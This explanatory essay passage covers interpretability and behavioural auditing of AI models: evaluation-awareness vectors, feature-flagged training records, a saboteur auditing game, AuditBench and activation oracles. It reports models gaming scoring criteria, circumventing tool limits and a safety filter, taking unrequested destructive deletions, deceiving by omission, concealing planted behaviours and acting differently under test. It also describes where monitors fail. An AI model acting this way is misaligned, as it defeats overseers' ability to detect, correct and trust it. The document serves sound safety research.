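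In this case, researchers first learned from the model's own text that it recognised tests. Looking inside the model then let them estimate how much that recognition affected its behaviour, including when the model did not mention it. In one example, the model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. It deleted them once the researchers suppressed the vector, so the flaw they found was partly in the tests.

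Anthropic obtained related evidence from the model's outputs alone. A language model chooses each piece of text using logits, as an image classifier chooses a class. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one:

$$z' = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word with a logit of 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets 5. The exaggerated model's output mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the real model's output hadn't mentioned them. This method needs both models' scores but no interpretation of activations. The result suggested that the real model was aware of being tested, though it didn't show what the model would do without that awareness.

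For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again suppressed the model's internal signs of being tested, both in automated audits and in tests of deception, flattery and knowledge of biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested and relies on evaluators largely from the same model family, which may share the same assumptions. The critique argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

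### Flaws first noticed inside

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes the clearest case of internal inspection coming first. During training, Anthropic regularly sampled records of the model's work and measured how strongly certain features fired in each. The researchers chose features for concepts they had listed in advance, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and added others they had noticed in other investigations. A program flagged a record if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged records into groups and discarded those where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

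In one of the records, the model had searched its files until it found the criteria that would determine its score. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired during the search. In another, it had got around the limits of its tools by opening an application finder and running commands through it. In a third, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug in the training setup had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame fired. Anthropic worried that rewarding this solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

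Anthropic writes that it sometimes mitigated the problems it found this way. These cases come closer to the fifth condition than anything in the atlas work, because the developer acted on a signal from inside a model before releasing it. Anthropic did not use the features as a training signal, which avoids the danger that the model would learn to keep the problems while no longer showing signs the tool can detect. It used the same kind of monitoring on Claude Opus 4.7.

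The third condition is harder to meet. The search for the scoring criteria is visible in the text of the record, so a program that read only the text might have flagged it too. The features determined which records people read, which is useful when there are too many to read them all, but a fair test would give a text-reading program the same number of flags. If the records resemble the reference set, the threshold also flags about one record in 100 for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. A list of concepts written in advance may also miss a flaw that nobody thought to list, which is the weakness Adebayo and colleagues found in TCAV. The added features reduce this problem but don't remove it.

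Another investigation of Mythos Preview began with destructive actions that early versions of the model had taken while working for Anthropic's staff, such as deleting files that nobody had asked them to delete. Researchers cut off the records of these episodes just before the destructive action, then let the model continue while they added or subtracted various vectors. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration, or for traits such as caution, had the opposite effect. This helps explain what drives the behaviour and would have been hard to guess from the outside, but the researchers already knew about the destructive actions before they looked inside the model.

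The investigation also shows that readings of a model's internals can be ambiguous. In one episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for evasion and secrecy fired. A different tool, which translates activations into words, suggested that the model was treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two readings by concluding that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor who had seen only the features might well have called the model deceptive.

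With Claude Opus 4.5, too, Anthropic first found cases where the model deceived by omission through its evaluations, and interpretability researchers then followed up on them.

### Release checks based on behaviour

Anthropic has also used an auditing game to test its usual pre-release checks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar part in the real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

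The agent's summaries and average scores picked out only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misconduct. Bowman found the evidence by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores.

The game used only the models' behaviour, so it isn't evidence for internal inspection. It also doesn't show that inspection is unnecessary, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. They list concealment and awareness of being tested as the next things to try, and a model's behaviour is least reliable as evidence in those cases.

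Models' behaviour also later led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. Anthropic made the change in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Where simpler methods do better

The 56 language models in *AuditBench* differ in how well they conceal their planted behaviours, and internal tools did worse on the models that concealed them better. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either good examples alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The table compares an AI agent's average success with internal tools to its success when it could only chat.

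| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Good examples | Almost none |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

Across all the models, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with them. It succeeded 58% of the time with its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Almost all of that advantage disappeared on the hardest models (the bottom row), where no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points. So a model that hides its behaviour well can defeat methods that question it from outside, but these results give no sign that internal tools work better on such models.

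Tools can fail by misleading the agent. One tool pushed the target model's activations towards honesty, and the model then often admitted to faults it did not have. The agent followed up these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent failed to use the evidence a tool gave it. A sparse autoencoder showed features for programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles.

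Internal tools did help with some behaviours. In one group of models trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting. It found it in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation as a subject, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But with two of the tools that worked from outside the model, it found the behaviour in 15.

The researchers say these results might understate what internal tools can do. They had to filter the raw readings heavily before the agent could use them, more work on the tools would probably help, and better agents may draw better conclusions from good evidence. They say the results might also overstate what the tools can do, because planting a behaviour with brief extra training alters a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely.

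### Oracles that may only be reading the text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activation vectors as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. If it worked well, readers of an atlas would no longer have to decide what an icon shows, which is the step where they are most likely to go wrong. Anthropic's tool for describing Mythos Preview's activations in words is similar but was trained differently.

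*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called text inversion. A model's activations contain a lot of information about the text it is reading, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, as anyone with the text could. Suppose an auditor asks whether a model is about to flatter a user who has just shared a poem and asked for praise. The oracle might work out that the user shared a poem and wants praise, and guess "yes". Even if the guess is right, the auditor has learned nothing they couldn't have guessed from reading the conversation.

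Oracles also produce made-up details and answers too vague to check. Bauer and colleagues reduced both faults, mostly with better training questions. They had another model write questions that were hard to answer from the text so far but might be answerable from the activations. Their oracles still often produced made-up details. The oracles they trained for particular tasks never did better than linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, as the last layer of InceptionV1 does.

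Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the oracles' poor results came from how people had scored them. On a test for flattery, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But given one case with flattery and one without, it gave "yes" a higher score for the case with flattery 83% of the time. Oracles also did better with activations from more of the text. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, an oracle given only the last activation scored 1.26 out of 5. Given the last 50, it scored 2.10, higher than the original model did when asked the same question and given the full text.

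Asking the oracle the same question ten times helps to catch made-up answers. In a test where a model was hiding a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers that at least eight of the ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. The number of correct answers per 100 questions therefore fell from about 47 to about 18. That may be acceptable to an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations, but probably not to one who wants to catch everything.

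Anthropic relies on a similar check. It warns that its tool may make up details, but treats a concept as solidly established if the tool mentions it consistently, especially at several positions in the text. This guards against random invention but helps less against text inversion, because an oracle that is reading the text will also find the same concept repeatedly. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings an auditor could reach the same insight by reading the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They expect oracles to be most useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down, and do not think the failures of current oracles are a reason to rule out the approach.
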